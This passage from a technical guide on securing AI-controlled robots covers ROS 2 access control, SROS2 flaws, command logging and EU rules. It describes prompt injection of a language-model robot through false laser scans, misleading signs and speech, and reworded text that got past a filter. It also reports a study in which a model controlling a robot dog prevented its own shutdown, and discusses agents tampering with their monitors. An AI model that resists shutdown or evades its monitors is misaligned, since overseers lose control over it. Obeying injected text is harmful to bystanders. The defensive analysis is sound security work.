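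Even then the standard will apply only in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes homes, medical robots in hospitals, nuclear sites and any robot whose human operator has sole control of its speed and direction. A separate Part 2 will cover integrating the robots into applications. In August 2026 China's industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including some on safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

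The *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* article on Automation.com notes that until such standards exist, companies that use humanoids bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls. An installer can still apply the coverage test from aviation by asking how the humanoid would stop partway through each thing it does. A good first case is climbing a step with a full box.

### Harm at a permitted speed

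Safety-rated functions are no better than other physical limits at detecting a harmful task. An arm with an effective mass of 2 kg moving at 0.1 metres per second stays within even the energy limit that Römer and colleagues set for a hand their arm could trap. That speed is enough to put a knife in a toy basket or turn on a gas tap.

A robot can also create a hazard when nobody is nearby. Speed and separation monitoring would let a mobile robot work at full speed in an empty corridor, even if it were parking a trolley in front of an emergency exit. If a safety function stopped the robot afterwards, the trolley would still block the exit, and a stop during the manoeuvre might leave the robot there as well.

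The emergency stop is the only safety-rated function that can interrupt such an act for the right reason, because the person who presses the button understands what the robot is doing.

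## Controlling who may send commands, and known middleware weaknesses

A relay or a trusted controller can act only on commands that reach it, so an installer also has to keep other programs from bypassing it. ROS 2 does not prevent this by default. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) explains that DDS lets any program join a domain without proving its identity. Once it has joined, the program can publish to the velocity topic. SROS2 is the set of ROS 2 tools that turns on the authentication, access control and encryption available in DDS.

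### Certificates and signed permissions

The robot's owner first creates a certificate authority, a secret signing key whose signatures all the robot's programs trust. According to *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019), each process then needs a private key, a certificate that ties the matching public key to a name, and two files signed by the authority. The governance file sets rules for the whole domain, such as whether to admit programs without a certificate. The permissions file lists what the named process may do, including the topics it may publish or subscribe to. A program can't give itself more access by editing its permissions file, because the signature would no longer match.

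*Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (Kim, Smereka and colleagues, 2018) describes the three-message handshake that two processes complete before they exchange data. The first process sends its certificate, a public value for agreeing on a shared key, and a fresh random number. The second replies with its own certificate, value and random number, repeats the number it received, and signs the whole reply. The first then signs a message that contains both numbers. Because the numbers are new each time, nobody can pass the handshake by replaying an earlier one. The two processes then encrypt their messages with AES-GCM, a standard method that hides the contents and reveals any alteration.

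Access control can close the gap that renaming leaves open in ROSMonitoring. Suppose the policy publishes its velocities to a topic called `/cmd_vel_raw`, and a relay checks them and republishes the acceptable ones on `/cmd_vel`. Suitable permissions might look like this:

| Process | May publish to | May subscribe to |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | `/cmd_vel_raw` | Camera, laser scanner, wheel odometry |
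| Relay | `/cmd_vel` | `/cmd_vel_raw`, laser scanner |
| Motion controller | Wheel odometry | `/cmd_vel` |
| Sensor drivers | Camera, laser scanner | Nothing |

With these permissions, the motion controller accepts velocities only from the relay. Routes outside DDS, such as serial ports, still need their own blocks.

In SROS2, an enclave is the set of security files that a process uses. Nodes in the same process share an enclave, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note, and therefore share its permissions. If an integrator loaded the relay into the policy's process to reduce latency, the policy would gain the right to publish to `/cmd_vel`, so the relay needs its own process. It should also run under a separate user account so that the policy can't read the relay's private key from the disk.

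### Two settings and their spelling

SROS2 is off by default. To turn it on, the installer sets the variable `ROS_SECURITY_ENABLE` to `true`. For strict protection, the installer must also set `ROS_SECURITY_STRATEGY` to `Enforce`. Both values are case-sensitive, and misspelling either one leaves strict protection off. If the second is written `enforce`, for instance, ROS 2 stays in permissive mode, and a program that can't find its security files starts without any security.

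This failure is easier to notice when it affects only some programs. Secured programs don't communicate with unsecured ones, so if only the relay starts without its security files, the robot won't move and someone will investigate. But if an update moves the whole folder of security files, every program may start unsecured. The robot then works normally, but anyone on its network can send it commands. An installer can check for this by publishing a harmless test message from a program without a certificate and confirming that nothing receives it, as AutonomyOps does for its bridge.

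### Working out the permissions

Writing permissions by hand for dozens of nodes is slow, so SROS2 includes a tool that inspects a running robot and drafts them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried it on a simulated TurtleBot3 with Nav2 and a mapping package. The tool takes a snapshot, which captures lasting connections such as a subscription to the laser scanner but easily misses brief ones such as service calls and ROS action requests. The researchers therefore had to switch on enforcement, run the robot, collect the "access denied" errors, add the missing permissions, and repeat until everything worked.

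This method finds the permissions that a robot needs in ordinary use, which rarely involves safety functions. If nobody cancels a navigation goal during the trial runs, the permissions may leave out the cancellation service, and the omission will go unnoticed until a supervisor program first tries to stop the robot. The trial runs should therefore include every stop, cancellation and handover to a trusted controller.

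A snapshot also records what programs do, even when they shouldn't be doing it. If the policy publishes directly to `/cmd_vel` while the tool is watching, the draft will permit it. So someone has to compare the draft with the inventory of command paths before signing it.

Coding agents are a further difficulty because they write new programs while the robot is running, so nobody can observe those programs in advance. The simplest arrangement is to give everything the agent writes one enclave with the agent's own narrow permissions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues allow wildcards, which permit every topic whose name fits a pattern, when names change during operation. They consider wildcards a compromise because fixed permissions are easier to interpret and less likely to contain mistakes. A wildcard that covers a command topic would defeat the purpose of the relay.

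The effort may partly explain why robots often run without this protection. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an earlier survey of the ROS community in which 73 percent of participants thought they had invested too little in protecting their robots, and only 26 percent said they had invested. They attribute the gap to inexperience and to tools that are hard to use.

### What the protection costs in delay

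Kim and colleagues measured the delay in 2018, soon after the first full release of ROS 2. They sent messages of 16 to 12,000 bytes between two computers, connected first by cable and then by Wi-Fi. On the cable, message size made almost no difference to the delay without encryption. With SROS2, the delay grew with message size and almost doubled in some cases. SROS2 also cut the amount of data the connection could carry by almost half.

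They found that a virtual private network, or VPN, which encrypts all traffic between two computers, usually added less overhead than SROS2. A VPN can't replace permissions, though, because it keeps outsiders off the connection but doesn't restrict which topics a program on either computer may use.

Later results are less uniform. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) compared an unsecured ROS 2 network with one protected by DDS security, a VPN or both, and warns that a VPN's encryption and routing can add delay too. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) found the clearest increase in delay with 32-byte messages on a wired network, because encryption and integrity checks take a fixed amount of time per message. Larger messages took about as long with security as without it. These tests used different hardware, software versions and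 network links, so none can replace a measurement on the robot itself.

A velocity message holds six eight-byte numbers, so it is one of the small messages affected by the fixed overhead of encryption. The patient-monitoring system reduced this overhead by encrypting messages in batches. Batching is reasonable for a log but not for driving, because the first command in a batch has to wait for the others.

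Even so, delay is a weak reason to leave commands unprotected. Cardenas and colleagues measured delays of less than a millisecond for DDS messages on a local network. If security quadrupled that delay, it would add less than 3 milliseconds, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel less than half a centimetre in that time. A relay such as ROSMonitoring adds more delay than that to each ROS action.

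Camera images and laser scans are a harder case because the loss of capacity matters more. An integrator might want to sign the images, so that nobody can alter them, without also encrypting them, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that SROS2 makes it difficult to configure signing and encryption separately.

*Analyzing Interoperability and Security Overhead of ROS2 DDS Middleware* (2022) compared three DDS products from different suppliers and found that turning on security changed which combinations worked together. An integrator who adds a computer to a manufacturer's robot should therefore test the connection with security on from the start.

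### Four flaws in SROS2

Correct settings are not enough if the access-control mechanism has flaws. In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) used a model checker to look for such flaws. They reduced the communication code of ROS 2 to 23 key functions and used these to build a formal model of an owner who issues permissions, nodes that load them and DDS participants that enforce them. They then wrote six requirements in temporal logic, such as "a participant's right to publish always matches what the owner declared", and had the model checker search for violations.

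The search and the analysis that followed found four weaknesses in all three ROS 2 versions examined. The assumed setting was a team of robots with SROS2 correctly configured, in which an attacker controls one robot with valid credentials.

| Weakness | Precondition | Consequence | Repair status in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old permissions files stay valid after the owner replaces them | Control of a robot that once had wider permissions | The robot keeps access that the owner has withdrawn | Instructions for revoking certificates by hand; no complete automatic fix |
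| DDS loads permissions only when a program starts | Control of a robot whose program is still running | The same | No lasting fix; the owner can make every participant leave and rejoin |
| By default, the outer part of each message has a signature but no encryption | Access to the network traffic | The traffic reveals which robots use which topics, and so what they are doing | Patches existed, but not in the main version |
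| Permissions files are readable, and official examples list more than necessary | Access to one robot's file | The file reveals other robots' permissions | Owners can write narrower files |

The first two weaknesses matter most for command checks, because they let a robot send commands after it has lost the right to do so. Deng and colleagues confirmed the first three in simulation and on three TurtleBot3 robots. In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot kept access to the automatic doors in areas it had already cleaned, and closed them on other robots.

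On the real robots, they used the retained access to send the control station false positions for another robot, so the station planned the wrong route for it. When that robot's own obstacle avoidance was switched off, it ran into walls and other robots. When obstacle avoidance was on, the robot stopped instead of colliding, because this local check didn't depend on the station's information.

According to the abstract, the latest version of SROS2 includes the suggested mitigation, but for the first weakness, the ROS 2 maintainers had only added instructions for manual revocation to the development version. Deng and colleagues argue that the first two weaknesses can't be fully patched in a team of robots with unreliable network connections, because the owner can't constantly observe what every robot has loaded.

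Their own remedy encrypts each message for a specific list of recipients and lets those recipients verify the sender. It stopped all three tested attacks, but it added about 4 milliseconds per message and raised processor use during navigation from 42.5 to 62.9 percent. SROS2 alone hardly increased processor use.

The first two weaknesses do not affect a single robot whose permissions never change. They matter when an installer wants to narrow the policy's permissions, perhaps after an incident. The installer then has to issue a new permissions file, revoke the old certificate, restart the policy's process and confirm with a test message that the old access is gone. There may be other weaknesses, because the model checker examined a small system with two nodes and two topics and was designed to report only real flaws, not to find all of them.

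### Programs from different suppliers

Much of the software on a typical robot comes from outside developers. *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2025) examined 54 open-source ROS 2 projects and found that 45 used packages from other developers, often for important functions such as planning. The paper also studied what happens if one supplier's program is malicious and can reach the other programs only through ROS 2 messages.

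Besides domain numbers, ROS 2 separates programs with namespaces, which add a prefix to the names of a program's nodes and topics. A malicious program can escape both by starting a new node with different settings, because the new node doesn't inherit its parent's restrictions. In a simulated office, a cleaning robot that belonged in the public area took control of a door meant for a delivery robot. SROS2 has a related weakness. Its enclaves are only loosely tied to particular nodes, so a program that obtains a copy of another program's security files can use that program's permissions. This attack works only if those files leak, which is a strong argument for separate user accounts and containers.

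Permissions also apply to a topic as a whole. Many ROS 2 programs share a topic called `/tf`, on which they publish the positions of the robot and its parts. A program with permission to publish there can publish a position for any of them. Xia and colleagues demonstrated this with Autoware, a software stack for self-driving cars, by adding false estimates that moved the simulated car's calculated position away from its real one. The receiving programs could not identify which publisher had sent each message.

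The remedy for a command topic is to permit only one publisher, like the relay in the example above. Any message on `/cmd_vel` must then have come from the relay, even though the message doesn't name its sender. If the policy and a remote-control program both had permission, the motion controller could not tell their commands apart. RIPS also relies on SROS2 for its rules about senders, so it benefits from the same restriction.

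A third finding is that programs can expose data by passing it on. In Autoware, one topic carried detailed system faults that ordinary programs had no need to read, but another program republished much of the same data on an open topic for display. Programs can pass on commands too. A policy that may send navigation goals but may not publish velocities can still move the robot, because Nav2 turns those goals into velocities and publishes them under its own permissions. Integrators usually intend this, but it means a list of who may publish to `/cmd_vel` doesn't show everyone who can cause motion.

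Bridges to ROS 1 create a larger security gap because ROS 1 has no comparable access control. Many projects use such a bridge to copy messages between ROS 1 and ROS 2 topics of the same name. ROS 2 treats every copied message as coming from the bridge, which has valid credentials. In a test with SROS2 switched on, a program without permission for a camera's topics used the ROS 1 side to read the camera's images and change its settings. If the bridge carried a velocity topic, the same weakness would affect the wheels. An installer who can't remove the bridge should keep command topics off it and give it permission only for the topics it needs to carry.

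Xia and colleagues reported the problems with privileges, enclaves and the bridge to the ROS 2 development team, which acknowledged and discussed them, but the paper reports no fix. It recommends tying each enclave to a specific node, authenticating individual messages and hiding the internal functions that let a program escape its restrictions, although some legitimate programs may use those functions.

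It also presents a tool that reads a package's source code and lists the topics it could create. On 123 packages, the tool found 92.6 percent of the 539 topics that the researchers had identified by hand, and about 3 percent of the topics it listed didn't exist. The tool would help with the inventory of command paths because it can find topics that a program hasn't used yet. But it missed about 40 topics, any of which could be a command topic.

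### A faulty check of the permissions file

SROS2 relies on DDS products to verify the signature on each permissions file, and some of them did it incorrectly. Tenable's *CVE-2023-24011* (2025) describes how these products misused a function in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, when they validated the signature. An attacker with a valid certificate could exploit this to create nodes that take full control of a secured DDS system. Only the signature prevents a program from granting itself permissions, so a flaw in checking it undermines the whole table of permissions for the policy, the relay and the controller.

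The entry rates the severity as high, at 8.2 out of 10, which is hard to reconcile with the description. The score is based on a serious loss of confidentiality, some loss of availability, and no effect on integrity, meaning no false or altered data. On a robot, false data includes false commands. With a high effect on integrity, the same formula would give 9.4, which counts as critical. An installer who sorts vulnerabilities by score could therefore give this one too low a priority.

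Tenable lists no affected versions and no fix. Although the flaw's number dates from 2023, the entry appeared only in January 2025, so a robot built in between may contain the flaw without any public notice having reached its integrator. The integrator can ask the supplier of the robot's DDS product which release checks signatures correctly. If the robot's manufacturer supplies the middleware as part of a fixed software image, upgrading to that release may also depend on the manufacturer.

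### Whether Zenoh changes the picture

In Zenoh, a newer alternative to DDS, each process opens a session as a peer, a client or a router. This differs from DDS, according to Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware*. ROS 2 systems that use Zenoh commonly run a router that helps sessions find one another and forwards data between them. *Modern Middlewares for Automated Vehicles* (2024) notes that Zenoh supports authentication and can run over TLS, the encryption used for secure websites.

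Zenoh can therefore protect messages, but not through the DDS plugins that SROS2 configures. In 2022 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues still listed support for middleware other than DDS as future work. Someone who switches a secured robot to Zenoh can't assume that the old permissions still apply. The robot may drive exactly as before, because ROS 2 hides the difference between DDS and Zenoh from the programs that run on top of it. After the switch, every permission that matters needs a new test, especially whether the policy can publish to `/cmd_vel`.

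Replacing DDS with another protocol should avoid the faulty signature check, which affects DDS products. But Deng and colleagues argue that it would not solve the problems they found in SROS2, because these come from SROS2's design. Allowing two publishers on one command topic would also still be a mistake. A router could be a convenient place for access control if all messages had to pass through it, but it would then need the same protection as any other check.

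### False scans and misleading signs

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) shows how the unsecured defaults can affect a robot controlled by a language model. The experiments used a simulated TurtleBot3 with DDS security off. In one set, ordinary code turned data from the laser scanner's topic into a description of the robot's surroundings, and the model used that description to choose whether to drive on, turn or stop. A program with network access published false scans to that topic.

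The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did what the attacker wanted in all 90 runs. It turned the robot away from an obstacle that wasn't there, and it stopped the robot when the false scan showed obstacles all around it. It also stopped the robot when the scan showed a clear path ahead but obstacles in the other seven directions.

Dorzhiev expected the perfect score, because the software put the scan into the model's instructions as fact and gave the model nothing to compare it with. Conventional navigation software that relied on the same scan would probably have turned or stopped too, so the score doesn't show that this model is unusually easy to deceive. Dorzhiev also points out that an attacker with this access could publish velocity commands directly.

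A monitor would have more trouble detecting a false scan than a false velocity command. A false velocity command comes from the wrong program and may be abnormally fast, whereas the command that follows a false scan comes from the right program, has a normal speed and fits the obstacles in the log. A command filter that measured distances from the same topic would use the same false data. Sensor topics therefore need access control as much as command topics do, which is why the table of permissions above lets only the sensor drivers publish camera images and laser scans. SROS2 would block the false scans if the attacking program had no permission to publish to the scan topic.

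It would not block the other two routes that Dorzhiev tested, spoken words and text in camera images. In both cases, the robot's own software converts the input to text and passes it to the model. Dorzhiev tried three kinds of misleading text on five language models, with 100 runs for each combination. On average, the robot went to the wrong zone in 83.5 percent of runs. Two of the models always resisted text that openly told them to ignore their instructions, but never resisted text laid out to resemble a system message. With speech, DeepSeek-V4-Flash obeyed the misleading instruction in 89 of 90 runs. Stronger models have appeared since, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

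A text filter in front of the model blocked all the known wordings and none of 20 harmless commands, but reworded versions got through in 58 of 570 trials. The filter first applied fixed rules, then sent only the text they marked as suspicious to a second language model. The rules had marked every successful reworded version as clean, so the second model never examined it. The filter covered only text from signs and speech, so the false scans reached the model unfiltered.

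### When the sender is genuine

The misleading sign reaches the model in an unaltered message from a program with a valid certificate. SROS2 does not block the message because every program involved is acting within its permissions. For the same reason, it does not block a policy that has valid credentials but selects a dangerous action.

Permissions, like the rules in AutonomyOps' demonstration, don't limit the speed in a velocity message. They also don't limit how many messages a process sends. Deng and colleagues say that fully protecting a robot against insiders who overload it with valid messages is an open problem. The relay therefore has to limit both the speed in each command and the rate at which it accepts commands.

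A motion controller with SROS2 can verify that a command for 1.5 metres per second came from the relay and that nobody changed it on the way. The command would pass both checks even if someone were standing in the corridor ahead, because neither tests whether the movement is safe.

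## Recording decisions, commands and movements

If a robot injures someone, an investigator will want to know why it moved as it did. A recording of the velocity topic contains the commands sent to the wheels, but not the policy's observations, the command it originally output, any change a check made to that command, or the robot's actual movement.

### A robot on a wet ramp

Suppose a delivery robot is climbing a wet ramp with someone walking behind it. The policy requests 0.8 metres per second forward, the check allows it, and the relay sends that command for three seconds. The wheels spin, and the robot slides backwards and hits the person's shin. An investigator who had only the commands would calculate that the robot had moved 2.4 metres up the ramp, away from the person, and might conclude that it couldn't have hit anyone.

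A record that could settle the matter has an entry for each step.

| Step | Entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Camera image and laser scan | Whether the policy had any sign of the wet floor |
| Request | 0.8 m/s forward | What the policy wanted |
| Check's decision | Allowed, because the limit is 1.0 m/s | Which rule applied and whether it was adequate |
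| Command sent | 0.8 m/s for three seconds | Whether the relay passed on what the check had approved |
| Wheel movement | 2.4 m forward | Whether the motors obeyed |
| Robot's movement | 0.3 m backward, from the laser scanner | What happened to the person |

The entries agree until the last one, so the failure happened between the wheels and the floor. If the policy had requested 0.3 metres per second and the relay had sent 0.8, the fault would be in the relay. A command with no recorded decision before it would suggest that commands can bypass the check.

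The wheel counts match the commands, so they don't reveal the slip. A robot that estimates its position only from its wheels would also place itself 2.4 m up the ramp. The record can reveal the slip only if it includes a measurement that doesn't depend on the wheels.

The entries for each request also need a shared identifier, since one request from a language model may lead to dozens of velocity messages. The log should include refused requests, as ROSClaw's does. It should also record the versions of the model and the rules, and the parameters in force at the time, because a verdict of "allowed" means little to a reader who can't find out what the limit was.

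### Comparing commands with motion

Some developers are building this comparison into ROS 2. *runtime_integrity*, a community package by zc_Liu, sits between the navigation software and the wheels and compares velocity commands with the robot's reported motion. It can start in a mode that only observes. When it intervenes, it writes a short record. An example in the Open Robotics forum thread *The accountability gap in ROS2* gives a requested speed of 0.8 metres per second, a sent speed of 0, and wheel slip as the cause.

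Without that record, the stop would look like a fault in the navigation software. But the tool infers "wheel slip" from measurements, so an investigator needs those too. The tool would find no mismatch on the ramp if the reported motion came only from wheel measurements. zc_Liu gives no error rates, and warns that the package does not make a robot legally compliant or replace safety-rated hardware.

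### The ethical black box

Aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 quantities. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, which they called an ethical black box. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people.

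The draft has fields for most of the steps in the table, with separate fields for the position the software commanded each motor to reach and the position the motor reached. It also has fields for camera images, sound, typed or spoken commands, and a code for each decision, with an optional reason such as "obstacle detected". Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot's operation.

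Nearly all of these fields are optional, however. The draft's example for a wheeled robot includes the actual wheel angles but not the demanded ones, so nobody could compare the two. The suggested default is to record motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, and camera images every ten. The robot in the earlier example took 1.1 seconds to brake to rest from 1.5 metres per second, so its whole emergency stop could fall between two records. A recorder for command checks should store every command and decision as it occurs.

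Investigators can use a black box to explain some kinds of decision better than others. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that a record of a robot's internal ethical reasoning would let investigators discover exactly why it had decided wrongly. That is plausible for software that applies written rules one after another. But as a participant in the forum thread objected, finding the reason for a neural network's decision is hard, if not impossible. A language model can write down a reason, but that text is another output of the model and may not describe the real cause. If the record contains the exact input and the model version, investigators can at least run the model again and test whether a different image would have changed its decision.

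IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines separate levels of transparency for groups such as users, bystanders, certifiers and accident investigators. A buyer could use it to specify how much an investigator must be able to find out, but would still have to choose a recorder and a data format.

### What rosbag2 records

*Rosbag2*, the usual recorder for ROS 2, stores timestamped messages in a file called a bag. It can record and play back topics, services and ROS actions. Services and ROS actions appear in the bag only if the programs involved publish copies of those exchanges, a feature called introspection that is off by default. A bag also lacks anything that is not sent as a ROS 2 message, such as the joint targets that ros2_control keeps in shared memory. It lacks a language-model agent's tool calls unless the integrator publishes them on a topic.

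Recording every topic isn't practical, because subscribing to them all can slow down the robot's other programs. The recorder may also drop messages if the processor, disk or network is too slow. It publishes counts of lost messages on a separate topic, which an installer should record as well. Without those counts, an investigator can't tell whether the recorder missed a command or nobody sent it.

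Other programs can pause or stop the recorder by calling its services, and the recorder discards messages that arrive while it is paused. The policy therefore shouldn't have permission to call those services.

A standard tool can copy a bag while leaving out chosen topics or periods, so a bag that opens and plays normally may still be incomplete. One fast recording preset described by ROS Index omits the checksums that would reveal accidental damage, and the documentation advises against using the preset for long-term storage.

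### Clocks that disagree

A record that combines logs from several computers can show events in the wrong order if the computers' clocks differ. Suppose the relay's clock is 0.3 seconds ahead of the safety controller's. If the relay sends its last driving command 0.1 seconds before someone presses the emergency stop, the combined record will show the relay sending that command 0.2 seconds after the stop.

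Network protocols can keep the clocks synchronised. NTP, the usual choice, typically brings computers on a local network within a few milliseconds of each other, and PTP is much more accurate with suitable hardware. Because synchronisation can fail unnoticed, the recorder should also log the difference between the clocks. In the black-box draft, the recorder does this by storing the robot's time next to its own.

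Even with perfect clocks, a recorder may receive commands in a different order from the one they were sent in. For example, a driving command delayed by the network may arrive after a stop command that another program sent later. According to a ROS changelog, the recording tool rosbag2 has stored the send and receive times supplied by the middleware since April 2024. It plays messages back in the order they were received unless the user selects the order they were sent, so an investigator should compare the two orders.

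### Storage and bystanders

Recorded commands take up far less space than recorded images. In *ros2 bag dropping some images after recording for around 20 seconds*, a user describes recording two cameras on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. Each camera produced 30 images per second at 640 by 480 pixels, and images began to go missing after roughly 20 seconds. At three bytes per pixel, the two cameras together produced 55 megabytes per second, or about 200 gigabytes per hour. Fifty velocity messages per second, with 48 bytes of data each, take up less than 9 megabytes per hour. Over 5,000 operating hours a year, the commands would take up about 43 gigabytes and the uncompressed images almost 1,000 terabytes.

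Requests, decisions, commands and movements are therefore easy to store long term, but most images must be deleted. Rosbag2 has a snapshot mode that keeps recent messages in memory, such as those from the last ten seconds, and writes them to disk when a program triggers it. A check could trigger a snapshot whenever it refuses a command. But the check refused nothing on the wet ramp, so the images would be gone by the time the injured person complained. Contact sensors, the emergency stop and a mismatch between commands and motion should also trigger a snapshot. Messages still in memory are lost if the computer loses power in the collision.

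The recorder in the black-box draft has a related weakness, because it overwrites its oldest records when its storage is full. If the robot goes back to work after an accident, the recorder may erase the evidence. Someone has to copy the data or take the robot out of service before that happens.

Images also affect people who never agreed to appear in them. EU data protection law treats pictures and voices of identifiable people as personal data. Even an operator with a duty to keep logs may collect only as much of this data as necessary and keep it only as long as necessary.

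Storing distances instead of images would protect bystanders' privacy, but it would hide one of the most important failures, a detector missing a person, because the record would contain only the false distance. Blurring faces before storage is a compromise, but investigators could not then rerun the model on the exact image it received. Another option is to keep original images briefly, limit who can open them, and retain only those from an incident for longer.

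### A chain of three entries

An operator who might be liable for an accident usually also controls the log. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. It uses a cryptographic hash function $H$, which turns any data into a short value. Changing the data changes the value, and finding different data with the same value is practically impossible. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

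$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, \text{entry}_n).$$

The table shows a chain for the ramp, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy requested 0.8 m/s | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Check allowed 0.8 m/s | 7c1e | b052 |
| 3 | Relay sent 0.8 m/s | b052 | 19d4 |

Suppose someone changes "allowed" to "refused" in entry 2 to blame the relay. The hash of entry 2 is then no longer b052, so it doesn't match the previous hash stored in entry 3. To hide the change, the person would also have to replace the hash stored in entry 3, and entry 3's own hash would then no longer be 19d4.

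Anyone who controls the whole file can do that. An outside party must therefore have received 19d4 before the change. This can be a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time and never receives the log. The outside copy also shows whether someone has cut entries off the end of the log. Without entry 3, the first two entries would still form a valid chain, but it would end in b052 instead of 19d4.

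Someone could rewrite the chain, throw away the old timestamps and obtain new ones, so developers in the forum thread recommend checking how long after the entries the timestamp was issued. If the robot sends out a hash once a minute, the operator has up to a minute to alter the newest entries.

A hash chain also helps with privacy. If it contains each image's hash instead of the image itself, the operator can delete images without breaking the chain, and investigators can still verify any image that someone kept. The black-box draft instead gives each record a separate, non-cryptographic checksum. This detects accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can recalculate its checksum.

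A valid hash chain with an outside timestamp proves that its entries existed in their current order by that time and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the entries are true, because a false laser scan is hashed the same way as an accurate one. The chain also lacks any event that the recorder didn't log, so it would remain valid even if a program bypassed the recorder and drove the wheels through a serial port.

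One developer in the thread has tried to close part of that gap with a tool called Sentinel Ledger. Its recorder writes a record of each command before forwarding it, and a gate near the motor accepts a command only if it arrives inside a record that extends the chain. The gate doesn't check commands that bypass it, and it can't verify that the record reached the disk. The developer has run the tool on a simulated conveyor, but not on a ROS 2 robot.

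Another contributor tested a separate chain-checking program, Quaill, with real ROS 2 recording software and a simulated robot. In the undisturbed run, all 1,694 links matched a message in the bag. When the contributor stopped the recorder early, the bag was empty and the checker could only report it as unreadable. When the program that writes the chain crashed and restarted, the checker wrongly reported inserted messages, a fault the contributor has since fixed. These are a developer's tests of their own tool, but they show that a recorder needs testing against crashes as well as tampering.

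### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk autonomous systems are not yet in force, contrary to the claim that opens the thread. In July 2026 the European Union postponed these rules and moved most of the AI requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation. As of December 2026, none of the duties in this table applies.

| Duty | What it covers | Date of application |
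|---|---|---|
| Log interventions and uploaded versions of safety software, for five years after the upload | Machinery in general | 20 January 2027 |
| Record data on safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and keep them for one year | Machinery with self-evolving behaviour or varying levels of autonomy | 20 January 2027 |
| Record events automatically under the AI Act | AI for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
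| Meet further AI requirements, including on logs, under the Machinery Regulation | High-risk AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself a machine | By 2 August 2028 |

The first two duties come from the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The regulation also requires a machine to identify the software it needs for safe operation and to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. A change to a parameter such as the Create 3's safety override would be natural to log under this rule.

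The one-year duty applies to software that performs a safety function, such as a system that detects people and stops the robot. On a plain reading, it doesn't cover a VLA that only chooses movements, so a manufacturer could comply without recording the VLA's inputs or commands. The data serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and the clause gives an injured person no right to see them.

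The AI Act's logging rules will still apply directly to some robots, such as a security robot that identifies people by their faces. Such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and its provider and user must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A model on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

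The European Commission has to add detailed requirements to the Machinery Regulation for AI safety components in machines. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on recording events and keeping logs. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

The Machinery Regulation excludes some robots, including those built specially for research and temporary use in laboratories. Robots that manufacturers placed on the market under the old rules before 20 January 2027 may stay on sale. But an installer who later adds an AI policy to one of them may take on the manufacturer's duties, including logging, if this counts as a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary.

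## Whether a capable policy could act outside the checks

Every check described so far assumes that the policy's commands reach it and that the policy can't alter it. A more capable model doesn't automatically break either assumption, because a model can act only through the programs that read its output. Whether it can bypass or alter a check depends on what those programs allow it to do.

### What the output can reach

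A VLA outputs a fixed number of values at each step, such as one target for each joint, and the program that receives them treats each value as a position or a speed. No combination of these values can open a file, change a parameter or start a program, however capable the network is. A VLA that outputs only motion values therefore has no second software channel to the motors. It can still send bad targets, but those go through the same filters and limits as any others.

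This holds for the neural network, but not necessarily for the process that runs it. That process may have permission to publish on any topic or to open the arm's network port, and a bug or an intruder could cause it to do either. Many robots also have a language model that directs the VLA, so what the language model can access matters too.

An agent with a fixed list of tools can do only what those tools do, however well it plans. But the tools may do more than their names suggest. A tool that sets parameters can change any parameter it accepts, which on a Create 3 could include the one that turns off the safety features. To find the real limit, an installer has to work out what each tool would do with the most extreme value it accepts. If one of the tools accepts terminal commands or program code, the list does little to limit what the agent can do.

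An agent that writes and runs its own programs, like those in OpenRUA, can access whatever its user account can access. If the monitor runs on the same computer under the same account, that includes the monitor's rules, its settings and the running program. The agent and the monitor are then inside the same trust boundary, meaning nothing protects one from the other. Such a monitor can still catch many mistakes in the agent's commands, but better rules won't prevent the agent from tampering with it.

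The agent could interfere with the checks without any hostile aim. Coding agents normally find out why software won't do something and fix it, and a check that blocks commands can look like a fault. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog prevented its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

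The resistance to shutdown may come from ambiguous instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier software test by Palisade and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main goal. The resistance stopped when the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown took priority. In the robot dog simulations, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. An installer should therefore write clear instructions, but not rely on them in place of isolation.

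The robot dog test involved a shutdown button, not a command monitor. There appears to be no public test of how often a coding agent on a real robot interferes with a separate monitor.

### Separating the monitor from the agent

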